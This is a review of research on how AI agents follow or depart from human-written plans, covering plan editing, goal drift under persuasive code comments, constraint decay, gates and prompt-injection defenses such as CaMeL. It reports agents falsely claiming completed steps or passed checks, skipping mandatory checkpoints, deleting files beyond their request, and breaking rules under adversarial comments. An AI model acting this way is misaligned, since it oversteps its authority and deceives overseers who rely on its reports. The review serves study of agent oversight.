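Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, give the best evidence on why generated skills fail or succeed. Their system starts from the task description, reads documentation, code repositories and web pages, and writes a skill. It then tests the skill on practice checks that it has built from those sources, and revises it up to three times. It never sees the real tests. On an earlier set of SkillsBench tasks, the results were:

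| Agent | No skill | Written in one pass from the model's own knowledge | OpenSkill | Human skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 23.9% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 44.8% |

On average, OpenSkill came within 0.9 points of the human skills with one model and 2.7 with the other, but the results varied widely by field. With Claude Opus 4.6, OpenSkill scored 59.9% in software, compared with 38.8% for the human skills, but zero in manufacturing, where the human skills scored 46.7%. With GPT-5.2, it scored 27.9% in health, compared with 90.0% for the human skills.

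These results fit the idea that what matters is the information available to the writer. A model that writes from memory adds little that the executor doesn't already have. A model that can read the relevant manual comes close to a person who has read it. In *SkillLearnBench*, a model that repeatedly revised its office-work skills on its own improved briefly and then got much worse, while one that could question a "teacher" with access to the human skill improved through all four rounds. (With fewer rounds, and across all the tasks, the teacher gave no average advantage.)

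Human authors should therefore keep their advantage longest when a plan depends on information that isn't written down anywhere a model can read it. Benchmarks can't measure that advantage because their organisers need tasks whose answers they can publish and check.

Belikova and colleagues also found a case in which more information wasn't enough. A model revised a skill for handling PDF files twice, once using records of project managers' tasks and once using records of data scientists' tasks. Each version was better than the original for its own job but between 4.8 and 7.5 points worse than the original for the other. Project managers wanted summaries for executives, while data scientists wanted data to load into their systems. A model can't infer from the PDF format which of these the user wants, so someone has to specify it, and that person is contributing a choice rather than more information.

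### Editing a plan and trusting it

In user studies, a model usually drafts the plan, and people edit or approve it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and acted in a simulation. The study divided participants into four groups, based on whether they could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and whether they could approve or correct each action the agent proposed.

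Half of the drafted plans had faults. One common fault arose because the software turned each main step into a single action, so if a step asked for two things, the agent might do only one. To fix this, a participant had to notice the problem and split the step, which takes knowledge of how the agent works rather than of banking or travel.

Involving people helped repair faulty plans and correct mistakes in execution, which improved the results. It was also hard work for participants and left them less confident in their decisions. On some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

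The study also asked participants whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce a correct result. Their trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan that experts had given the top rating or distrusted one with a lower rating. A person who trusted every unedited plan would have been right about three of the six. Editing a plan did not improve calibration, although the researchers had expected it to make people more critical of the plan. Supervising the execution did not make people better at judging its outcome either. This is probably because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong.

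This weakens the case for approval as a means of control. A company that has an employee sign off on every plan may get better plans, but the employee's approval is weak evidence that a plan is right. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining faults may be harder to spot, though someone would have to repeat the experiment with them to find out.

The tasks left participants almost no room for choices of their own. The requests came from UltraTool, a set of planning tasks for agents, and the researchers scored each run against a fixed sequence of correct actions. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether such choices help, because its participants worked on open questions from their own research. In Cocoa, an agent drafts a plan in a document, and the user can edit the steps, take over some of them, correct the results of a step and run the rest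 again. Sixteen researchers, most of them doctoral students, used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same GPT-4o agent.

Participants found Cocoa easier to steer towards something helpful than the chat (median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5), and nobody rated Cocoa lower. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use, and both had a median rating of 3.5 for how useful and insightful their output was. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but on this evidence people can feel much more in control of an agent without thinking its work is better. The writers who edited DOC's outlines also felt more in control.

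The participants completed 86 plan steps with Cocoa. They edited 28 of them (32.6%), reassigned 15 between themselves and the agent, and added 12. Most of the agent's steps therefore stayed as drafted, and several of the changes came after participants had seen some results. One person reran a search for papers to cover the venues they preferred. Another deleted a step about autonomous vehicles because it was a distraction. These two edits reflected what each person wanted from the work rather than correcting errors, and they would not have counted as improvements on a benchmark with a fixed answer.

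Feng and colleagues measured how much control people felt they had. They did not score whether the agent carried out the steps as edited, so the study doesn't measure adherence or responsiveness. The comparison also changed several things at once, since Cocoa users could edit both the plan and the results of each step. They acknowledge that it would have been useful to also compare Cocoa with a chat agent that had an editable plan. In a separate trial, seven researchers used Cocoa for a week and valued being able to decide explicitly which steps to do themselves.

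Neither study had people write a plan on their own and then check the agent's run against it. People should find this easier than checking a model's draft, because they know what they meant by each step and human plans tend to be short. But they would have the same blind spots when checking the run as when writing the plan. The person who forgot to pause billing during the database move would have found all five steps in order and approved the run.

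## Where do agents deviate from the plan, and why?

An agent may skip a step in its plan, add something, work in the wrong order, use a different method from the one prescribed, or stop early. The record of the run usually shows which of these happened but rarely why.

### What agents leave out, add and change

DeepSeek-V3 skipped many phases of a human-written coding plan when Liu and colleagues added runs of the existing tests to its start and end. It visited only 56% of the phases in runs that resolved the issue and 59% in the others.

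Agents sometimes omit a planned step for reasons other than forgetting it. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated cockpit on emergency procedures of the kind people write for pilots, and reviews 557 failed runs by four models. In some, the model listed a step and then left it out without explanation, or claimed at the end to have done something it hadn't. In another, deepseek-v4-pro remembered that the electrical fire procedure involved leaving the standby battery off, and wrongly did the same while restoring electrical power.

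Agents also do things they weren't asked to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder. Claude Code deleted everything in one folder, which held some junk, two project files and the only copy of a company's production passwords. The researchers tested each request with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Claude Code went beyond its instructions in none of the paired scenarios with the statement and in 17.1% without it. The rate also varied by coding tool, from 1.1% to 27.7% with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These were short requests rather than plans, but most plans also omit what the agent should leave alone.

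The clearest case of reordering is again in Liu and colleagues' plan with the extra tests. In successful runs, Devstral-small visited 96% of the phases but scored only 0.78 for order, mainly because it read the code before running the existing tests instead of after. In customer service, the wrong order can annoy or mislead customers. *PRISM* (2026), which draws on an evaluation of 35 conversational agents for businesses, gives the example of an agent that asks why a customer wants to cancel before checking whether they can.

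Sharma and colleagues found 11 cases of substitution in which an agent did arithmetic in its reply even though it had been instructed to use a calculator tool. In one, it wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. The sum is correct, so the customer would have no reason to suspect that the agent had skipped the tool.

Stopping early is a different failure from skipping a step and carrying on. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, separates agents that planned a subtask but never attempted it from agents that declared the job finished without recognising that work remained. In customer service, stopping early often means handing the customer to someone else. *PolicyGuide* (2026) audits 18 failures of its own system, which guides agents through a company's written policy. In 10 of them, the system's verifier transferred the customer too soon, so a component added to improve compliance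 can also cut a procedure short.

These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show which types of deviation are most common. User reports don't show this either. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for *Babysitting AI Agents* and identified 4,367 in which an agent had handled delegated work in a way its user did not expect. People tend to post about striking failures, so the researchers used the posts to collect kinds of failure, not to estimate how often they happen.

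### Which steps, and when

DOC's stories kept to their broad outlines but lost many of the smaller events, and coding agents deviate in a similar way. *AgentLens* (2026) summarises 32 reviews of whether coding agents followed their instructions, which often set out a numbered workflow. At least 10 reviews found problems with verification. Some agents ran narrower checks than the instructions required, exceeded the permitted number of retries, or reported that every check had passed when some had failed. Several of these runs did include a verification step, so a person who checked only that the step was present would have missed the problem.

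But agents also deviate from the main steps. At least 15 of the 32 reviews reported skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or a failure to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. Skipping a checkpoint is a particular concern for control because the plan's author intended to look at the work there.

The timing of a deviation can help rule out some explanations. An agent that starts editing when it should only be looking around, as one did in these reviews, has probably not lost track of its plan because of a long history. Deviations that become more frequent later in a run are harder to interpret. The plan may have lost influence, earlier errors may have caused more errors, or the agent may have read something that changed its course.

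### Habits and a fading plan

To show that something causes deviations, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. Liu and colleagues did this for habits by removing the plan. It is reasonable to infer that the habits come from training, but no one trained a model differently to check. The researchers also speculate that optimisation for short-term reward causes DeepSeek-R1's broken tool calls.

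Liu and colleagues proposed that a plan also loses influence as the context fills with files, error messages and earlier reasoning. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for this inside the model. They asked Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, to write a plan for a household task described in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. The model then carried out the task. Afterwards they replayed the same actions and observations to it, with the request for a plan and the plan itself removed. Before each action they compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its next word:

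contrast = 1 − cos(h₁, h₂)

Here h₁ is the hidden state with the plan in the history, and h₂ is the hidden state without it. The contrast is zero when the two point in the same direction, which would mean the plan made no difference to this measure.

Over 80 tasks, the average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. A smaller Llama model showed a similar fall. In Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it acts, the contrast instead grew over the run, to about 0.13.

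The drop does not show that Llama forgot its plan. Once the model acts on the plan, both histories include that action and the reasoning behind it, so even the history without the plan contains traces of it. The two histories also differ in length. In 31 runs that strayed from their plans, the contrast fell below 0.05 an average of about 4.5 steps before the first deviation. But the contrast falls early in most runs, so the drop would probably come before most deviations whatever caused them.

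In a separate behavioural test, Llama completed 56.7% of its runs when the software kept the full history, but only 22.0% when it kept just the basic instructions and the four latest messages. Keeping the plan as well didn't help (20.7%), so the agents needed something else in the history, probably a record of what they had already seen and done. In another experiment, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context barely changed the number of tasks solved.

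This conflicts with the finding that reminders helped Liu and colleagues' coding agents. The model wrote the household plans itself, and they listed only three to eight actions, so it may have easily worked out the next action from the room it was in. The coding reminders repeated a human-written plan that partly went against the models' habits. Neither experiment tested a current model on long runs with a plan it would not have chosen. Many developers already remind their agents of the plan without evidence from such a test. One developer described in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) required a detailed architecture plan and referred to it at each step.

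### Feedback from the task

Each action produces a result, and the newest result is often the most specific thing in the context. Liu and colleagues blamed long test output for DeepSeek-V3's trouble with the extra tests. They inferred this from the trajectories and did not check it directly by running the same tests with shortened output.

Agents can also give feedback too little weight. In some of the failures in *AeroCopilotBench*, models acted in ways that conflicted with the cockpit state they observed. Designing agents simply to pay less attention to results and more to the plan would therefore be a mistake.

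The best experimental evidence that something an agent reads during its work can override an instruction comes from a study of comments in code.

### Instructions that oppose a model's values

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule, then filled the code with arguments against it. The agents used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok Code Fast 1 and ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. The researchers put the rule in AGENTS.md, a file that OpenCode adds to the model's instructions. Each agent then received 12 programming requests, one after another, in random order.

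Each rule favoured one value over another. One version of an analytics project required the agent to send raw customer records to a data system, because anonymised ones would be less useful. The opposite version required it to anonymise every record. Another pair set convenience against security, with one rule to write test passwords into the code and one to keep them out. The last pair set efficiency against security, with one rule to rely on an earlier login check and one to repeat it for every sensitive operation. The rules were hard to misunderstand because the files labelled them mandatory and spelled out what to do in each of 12 modules.

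In half of the experiments, comments in the code argued for breaking the rule. The mildest read like tips from a colleague, and the strongest like urgent notices from the legal department. A simple program checked whether each piece of code followed the rule, for example by looking for the setting that turns anonymisation on. The researchers ran every combination ten times.

GPT-5 mini almost never broke the rule to send raw records when the code had no comments favoring privacy, but it broke the rule nearly every time when the code had them. When the rule instead required privacy and the comments favored useful data, it followed the rule. Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry. On the login check, GPT-5 mini at first followed the rule to skip repeated checks, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in all ten runs.

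Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted most clearly away from privacy. It told users that it was exporting full records without anonymisation to preserve the data for machine learning, although its instructions allowed no exceptions. An agent can therefore break a rule even when the rule supports a value favoured by safety training.

One version of the study's abstract states that drift "depends on" value alignment, adversarial pressure and accumulated context, while the other states that it "correlates with" them. The evidence differs for each factor.

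The evidence is strongest for pressure as a cause of drift, because the researchers compared the same rule with and without the comments. Reversing the rule was a good test of whether values also cause drift, but they had to reverse the comments too, and a legal notice about privacy may simply be more persuasive than a colleague's remark about useful data. The study also uses the difference in drift between the two versions to measure which value a model prefers, so that difference can't independently prove that the preference caused the drift.

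The effect of accumulated context is the least certain. By the ninth request, an agent has a longer history and has also read more arguments against the rule. The requests came in random order, which rules out harder requests at the end as the cause but doesn't separate the effect of length from that of repeated persuasion. Adding neutral comments of the same length would help separate them. In the password project, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the convenience rule more often as the run went on, even without opposing comments. A second model checked for deliberate violations there and found none, which suggests that those agents were failing to carry out the rule rather than rejecting it. The researchers acknowledge that their causal analysis is limited.

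These standing rules applied to all 12 requests, whereas a plan step usually comes up once. An agent can break a rule on the ninth request after keeping it on the first eight, but it can't skip a backup it has already made. An agent is therefore probably more likely to follow a step that opposes its values if the step comes early in the plan, before the agent has read much that conflicts with it. Suppose the billing company's plan ends with a step to export unmasked customer records for an auditor. An agent that has spent hours reading privacy notices in the code might mask the records and consider the step done. To test this in ordered plans, a study would have to move the same step to different points in the run, which this one did not do.

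### Requirements that agents keep at a cost

An agent can also follow all its requirements and do worse work because of them. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked coding agents to build the server side of a small publishing website from an empty folder. The researchers varied how much they prescribed about the program's structure. The program always had to support the same 19 operations, such as posting an article or deleting a comment, and the researchers checked these with the same 291 tests each time.

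At the lowest level, the agent only had to use a named web framework, a standard set of components for building web applications. The researchers then added up to three more requirements: dividing the code into four layers, using a particular database, and accessing it through a particular library. With eight frameworks, this made 80 tasks. The table shows the average percentage of tests passed by four of the combinations of model and agent software.

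| Model and agent software | Framework only | One more requirement | Two more | Three more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 in Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.2 in Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 |

The eight combinations that passed more than half of the tests at the lowest level lost an average of 30 percentage points by the highest. The size of the drop varied widely, and the decline was not always steady, as GPT-5.2's recovery shows. A program that passes most of its tests may still be unusable. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands met every requirement and passed every test in 41.7% of its runs at the lowest level and 8.3% at the highest.

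The agents mostly obeyed the constraints, although the name "constraint decay" suggests that they gradually stop. A run scored zero if it broke a structural requirement, and removing this penalty changed no average by more than 2.7 points. Of 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, only 1% failed because of a broken requirement, while about 71% produced a server that started but behaved incorrectly. The structural checks were fairly lenient. They searched the code for signs such as the name of the required library, so a program that loaded the library without using it could pass. Even so, the agents mainly failed by getting the functions wrong within the prescribed structure.

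The researchers measured the effect of each requirement by comparing tasks that differed only in that requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the score by 19.3 points, and requiring SQLite, a simpler database, lowered it by 14.3. Requiring the four layers lowered it by 9.1 points, and requiring the database library by less than two. The number of requirements therefore matters less than what each one involves. An agent without a database requirement can choose an easier way to store its data, so part of the drop from requiring a database may come from the task being harder. Testing whether a longer list of instructions lowers scores by itself would mean adding requirements that create almost no extra work.

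These requirements all apply at once, whereas an agent can take a plan's steps one at a time, so the 30-point fall is weak evidence about how many steps a plan can have. It is more relevant to steps that prescribe a method. If the billing plan said to copy the records with the company's own migration library, an agent would probably use the library but might copy some records incorrectly. A check that covered only whether the agent used the library would still show perfect adherence.

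### Written specifications in practice

Software developers have begun to work from much longer plans. In spec-driven development, a person and an AI tool write a specification of what the software should do before the agent writes any code. Böckeler (2025), a software engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three such tools (Kiro, GitHub's spec-kit and Tessl) and described the results in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. The article reports one person's experience with early versions of the tools, so it can't show how common its observations are.

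Kiro turns a request into requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks. Spec-kit has similar stages and adds a "constitution" of principles that apply to every change. In both, a model drafts most of the text and a person is supposed to review it. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants) with 16 criteria for judging the result.

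Even with all these documents, the agents often failed to follow every instruction. During planning with spec-kit, an agent researched the existing code and wrote useful notes about its classes. It later treated the notes as a specification for new code and generated the classes again, creating duplicates. At other times an agent applied an article of the constitution much too eagerly. Böckeler offers no tested explanation for either behavior. The duplicates look like a failure of fidelity, since the agent used the notes but misunderstood what they were for.

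Böckeler found spec-kit's documents tedious to review and thought ordinary AI-assisted coding would have given a greater feeling of control. The researchers who tried Cocoa had the opposite reaction to its editable plans, but those plans were short lists of steps, whereas spec-kit produced many files that repeated one another. A plan is unlikely to help its author notice deviations if it is too tedious to read.

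Shorter instructions leave more for the agent to guess. "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code," one developer says in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developer gives the example of an instruction to stop at a certain time. An agent may hard-code that time, whereas an experienced programmer would know to make it a setting people can change. Böckeler used Tessl to generate code several times from the same specification. The results differed, and Böckeler had to keep making the specification more precise to get more consistent code.

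## Does building the plan into the software work better than asking?

If an agent keeps skipping the backup in the billing plan, its owner can word the instruction more firmly or change the software so that the agent cannot continue without one. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues for changing the software. A model follows a rule in its prompt only some of the time, and in a long workflow each added rule leaves less attention for the others. The paper therefore proposes running the workflow as ordinary code that calls the model only where the work needs judgement, such as writing a summary.

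### From a request to a fixed program

The least restrictive way to give an agent a plan is to put it in the prompt. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, builds one of its two agents this way. A single prompt contains the whole procedure, with branches written as if-then statements, and the agent can use every tool at any time.

A gate is a check between steps. The agent works freely within a step, but the software blocks the next step until the check passes. For example, the software could withhold the copying tool until a backup file exists.

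More tightly, a program can hand the model one step at a time. The other agent in *Beyond IVR* has an orchestrator, a control program that interprets the result of each tool call and finds the next step in the procedure. It then replaces the prompt and changes the available tools, so the model can't jump ahead to a step it hasn't received. Some systems also restrict what the model can do within a step. *PolicyGuide* describes SOP-Agent, which permits only certain actions at each point in a decision graph, and FLAP, which limits the words the model can generate next. (DOC's controller only changed their probabilities.)

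The most restrictive way to build a plan into the software is to fix which actions the agent may take before it takes any. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. In the strictest, the model only picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results. In others, it commits to a list of tool calls, or writes a complete program, before any of the calls run. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss", the plan would be to read the calendar and then email a fixed address. The calendar's contents determine the text of the email but can't add another action.

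### Plans that models declared and then dropped

Oota and colleagues compared advisory and enforced plans directly, although models wrote all the plans. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld), web tasks (WebArena and Mind2Web) and bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified).

Each model worked under three conditions. With no plan, it simply chose one action at a time. With an advisory plan, it first wrote a plan, which then went into the prompt of the same step-by-step agent. In the enforced condition, the model named one of four planning modes, and a router sent the task to software built for that mode. The router is a fixed lookup with no model in it. The modes are:

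- Predefined: the model writes a complete plan, and the software hands over the steps one at a time without allowing changes.
- Sequential: the software hands over one step at a time, and the model can revise the remaining steps after each result.
- Hierarchical: the model splits the task into subgoals and then into smaller steps, which separate calls to the model carry out.
- Search: the model writes up to four competing plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best attempt.

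A rule-based program checked whether runs with an advisory plan followed the plan's order. It removed text from the plan that no action could match, then tried to match each remaining step to actions in the run. A run passed only if every step had a match in the declared order. Extra actions didn't count against it, so an agent told to take a mug from the countertop could search two countertops and still pass.

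The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1% (Gemma on SWE-bench Verified) to 67.9% (DeepSeek on WebArena), though the paper's abstract gives a range of only 22–45%. Longer plans survived much less often, as the results for Qwen3.6 show.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.7% | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
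| Mind2Web | 36.1% | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 42.2% | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because a longer plan has more steps to drop. On WebArena, the results for plans of up to seven steps are roughly what we would expect if agents had an 87% chance of keeping each step. At that rate, agents would keep every step in about 29% of nine-step plans and 19% of twelve-step plans, well above what Oota and colleagues observed at around those lengths. Agents therefore seem to drop steps at a higher rate when the plan is long, perhaps because harder tasks tend to have longer plans.

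The order checker is imprecise. Two people who judged 100 of the household runs agreed on only 71, and the checker agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. It can also fail a sequential run for a revision that sequential mode permits. But this error can't explain the low figures for predefined plans, which allow no revision. DeepSeek kept to the order of only 29.0% of predefined plans on Mind2Web and 29.6% on SWE-bench Verified.

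### Where the gain in success came from

With DeepSeek, success rose under enforcement from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, but only from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench Verified. These are the study's headline results, which use whichever mode turned out best on each benchmark. Success was lower when the router chose the mode.

| Model and benchmark | No plan | Advisory plan | Enforced predefined plan | Router's choice | Best mode, picked afterwards |
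|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Qwen3.6, ALFWorld | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% | 79.6% (search) |
| DeepSeek, SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| Qwen3.6, SWE-bench Verified | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| DeepSeek, WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
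| Qwen3.6, WebArena | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 40.4% | 57.7% (search) |

Handing an agent a finished plan is closest to the predefined mode, where the gains over an advisory plan were mostly small. On WebArena, DeepSeek scored 10 points lower in this mode than with an advisory plan. The large gains came from modes that let the agent break the task down further or try several plans. The models also couldn't tell which mode suited which task, since shuffling their choices at random among the tasks would have worked about as well.

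Search tried about 3.3 plans per household task, so it may have done better because it had more chances. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same judge pick one run. DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, and it would have reached only 60.0% if the judge had always picked a successful run when there was one. Extra attempts explain little of the rise to 91.8% with search. They may explain more for Qwen3.6, which reached 66.4% with the judge and would have reached 75.8% if the judge had always picked correctly, close to the 79.6% for search. The gain on SWE-bench Verified came from hierarchical planning, which makes one attempt but generally calls the model more often.

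The study automatically counts enforced runs as faithful because the software issued the steps in order, but the agent may not carry out a step it is given. On the household and coding tasks, the prompts for every mode except sequential describe the step or plan as a hint that the model should ignore if the task needs something else. As with Re3's outlines, the software enforced the order of the steps, but the model could depart from their content.

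Many enforced plans also went unfinished. With predefined plans, DeepSeek completed every step in 58.7% of household runs but only 1.0% of coding runs. It still resolved 37.2% of the coding issues, so at least a third of its coding runs succeeded without completing the plan. The study gives good evidence that structured software can help an agent finish a task, but very little evidence that it makes an agent carry out a particular step.

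### When asking does as well

Enforcement can also make an agent worse. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared putting a whole procedure in the prompt with using an orchestrator that gave the same model new instructions at every turn. Each arrangement handled 200 conversations per procedure. With the orchestrator, 24% of travel bookings, 9% of technical support conversations and 17% of insurance claims failed, compared with 11.5%, 0.5% and 5% with the procedure in the prompt. The insurance procedure had 55 steps, so the result isn't limited to short plans. However, a model judged the conversations on five quality criteria, and a conversation it rated as good could still omit a required step.

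*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) suggests why enforcement might lose its advantage as models improve. It gave agents the same record of a task's progress as a checklist, as instructions at each turn, or through a gate that blocked any action that conflicted with the record. Results with the checklist and the instructions improved with model capability, but results with the gate stayed flat. Those results depended on whether the record was correct, and an agent can't fix a wrong record by following it more closely. On outside benchmarks, results improved on τ²-bench but got worse on PM-Bench.

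The average benefit of a gate over a request should therefore shrink as models get better at following procedures. A gate may still be worthwhile for a step that must never be missed. An auditor who requires a backup gets more assurance from software that blocks copying until a backup exists than from a model that usually makes one.

### The arithmetic of gates

If errors at each step are independent, an agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 100 steps without a mistake in about 37% of runs.

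Suppose the software divides the work into ten blocks of ten steps, with a perfect check after each block. If a block fails, the software undoes whatever the attempt changed and the agent tries once more. The chance of completing a block on the first try is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The chance of failing twice is (1 − 0.904)², or about 0.009, so a block succeeds 99.1% of the time and all ten succeed about 91% of the time. Fewer than one block in ten needs a second try, so the extra work is small. Without retries, the success rate would stay at 37%, and the checks would only stop a faulty run sooner.

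Real checks are not perfect. *StateGate* (2026) points out that orchestration software often relies on the agent's own report that a stage is complete, so moving to the next stage doesn't show that the agent did the work. Let m be the share of faulty blocks that the check misses. A block then ends up free of mistakes with probability

a + (1 − a)(1 − m)a

The first term covers blocks that are right at the first try. The second covers those that the check catches and the agent then gets right. Over ten blocks, the results are:

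| Faulty blocks the check misses | Runs that pass every gate | Runs with no mistake | Runs that pass with a hidden mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 91% | 0% |
| 10% | 93% | 84% | 9% |
| 20% | 94% | 76% | 18% |
| 50% | 98% | 58% | 39% |

A check that misses more faulty blocks lets more runs pass, so a manager who watches only the pass rate would prefer the weakest check. False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the check catches every faulty block but wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones, the success rate falls from 91% to about 82%.

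How much a check misses also depends on the type of mistake. Comparing record counts, for example, would never catch the invented tax numbers.

The calculation also assumes that a second try is as likely to work as the first. This is reasonable for a slip such as losing count, and the clean state should help by removing earlier errors from the history. But an agent that tends to skip a particular step will probably skip it again. Software can also restore a database without being able to undo every action. For example, it can't take back payment reminders that customers have already read.

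### Programs written before the agent looks

To help prevent untrusted text, such as web pages or incoming emails, from changing what an agent does, some designs decide which actions the agent may take before it reads any of that text. Several later systems build on one of these designs, CaMeL (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL has one model write a Python program from the user's request and a separate model process the untrusted text. The separate model might extract a date from an email, but it can't add a step to the program.

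Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the loss "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, where agents use clearly defined tools such as a calendar and an email program. The loss occurs because, as *Twin Agent* (2026) notes, the plan can't use information that appears only during the run unless the system allows replanning or some restricted feedback. Whoever writes a fixed plan therefore has to foresee everything that might happen. As a compromise, *Kaer* (2026) lets the system repair the unfinished part of a plan during the run, but only with a fixed set of operations.

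Foreseeing everything is much harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write plans for such tasks without seeing the screen. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

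Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure gives the agent five attempts at each task. Of the 109 tasks that an ordinary agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the agent with a fixed plan solved 62 (57%) within five attempts and only 31 (28%) on the first. The ordinary agent would probably also fail some of the 109 if it tried them again, so these figures somewhat overstate the loss.

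A fixed program can also improve success if it has good tools. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, which turns a request into a tested Python program before it sees any content from the live website. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An agent that chose each action as it went completed 66.7% with the same functions available and 55.1% with only a browser. Baya's lead over the better of the agent's two versions was 22.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

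Some of the lead came from features other than fixing the plan in advance. Baya tests its program against simulated responses before running it. If the program fails, Baya can rewrite it up to three times, using error messages that exclude the website's content. The form of the plan also mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the version that writes programs averaged 82.4% across the four sites, while an earlier version that wrote a structured list of operations averaged 66.9%.

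Baya is also slow and takes a lot of preparation. A task took 327 seconds on average, compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with the same functions, and cost about twice as much. The researchers had to build the functions for each website by hand, and someone would have to maintain them as the site changed. Some tasks took more steps. On the shopping site, a person can reorder an item by clicking a button, but Baya's program had to find the old order, create a cart, add the item, fill in the shipping and billing details and submit the order.

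Baya cannot handle a request to find an email from the user's boss and do whatever it says, because the required actions are unknown until the agent reads it. An earlier analysis that Chow and colleagues cite found no tasks of this kind in WebArena, so Baya's score there doesn't reflect this limitation.

In CaMeL and the two systems built on its approach, a model writes the program from a person's request. If the model misinterprets the request, the software enforces the wrong program. The person can read the program before it runs, which is impossible when an agent decides each action as it goes, but a program with 40 branches is hard to review.

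### Training models to follow a plan

Enforcing the plan in software doesn't change the model's preferences, whereas training could in principle remove its preference for skipping a step.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, took a different approach and trained the model that writes the plan. Their method, EAGLET, starts with plans that advanced models such as GPT-5 write from records of successful runs. Two versions of an executor, one more skilled than the other, attempt each task with and without the plan. If the plan makes either version do worse, EAGLET discards it. The planner learns from the remaining plans and then improves through reinforcement learning. It earns a reward from each executor that does better with its plan than without:

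reward = (1 + α)^(n₀ − n₁)

Here n₀ is the number of actions the executor took without the plan, n₁ is the number it took with the plan, and α sets the weight given to shorter runs. This reward is zero if the plan didn't improve the result. The executors don't change during training.

The resulting plans helped weak executors most. Average scores across household tasks, simulated science experiments and online shopping rose from 39.5 to 59.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1, and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. These scores measure how well the agents did the tasks, not how closely they followed the plans.

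EAGLET trains a planner to fit its plans to the agent, but a person who wants control needs the agent to follow the plan they give it. A planner trained this way would tend to drop an auditor's backup, because the backup takes extra actions and doesn't improve the score.

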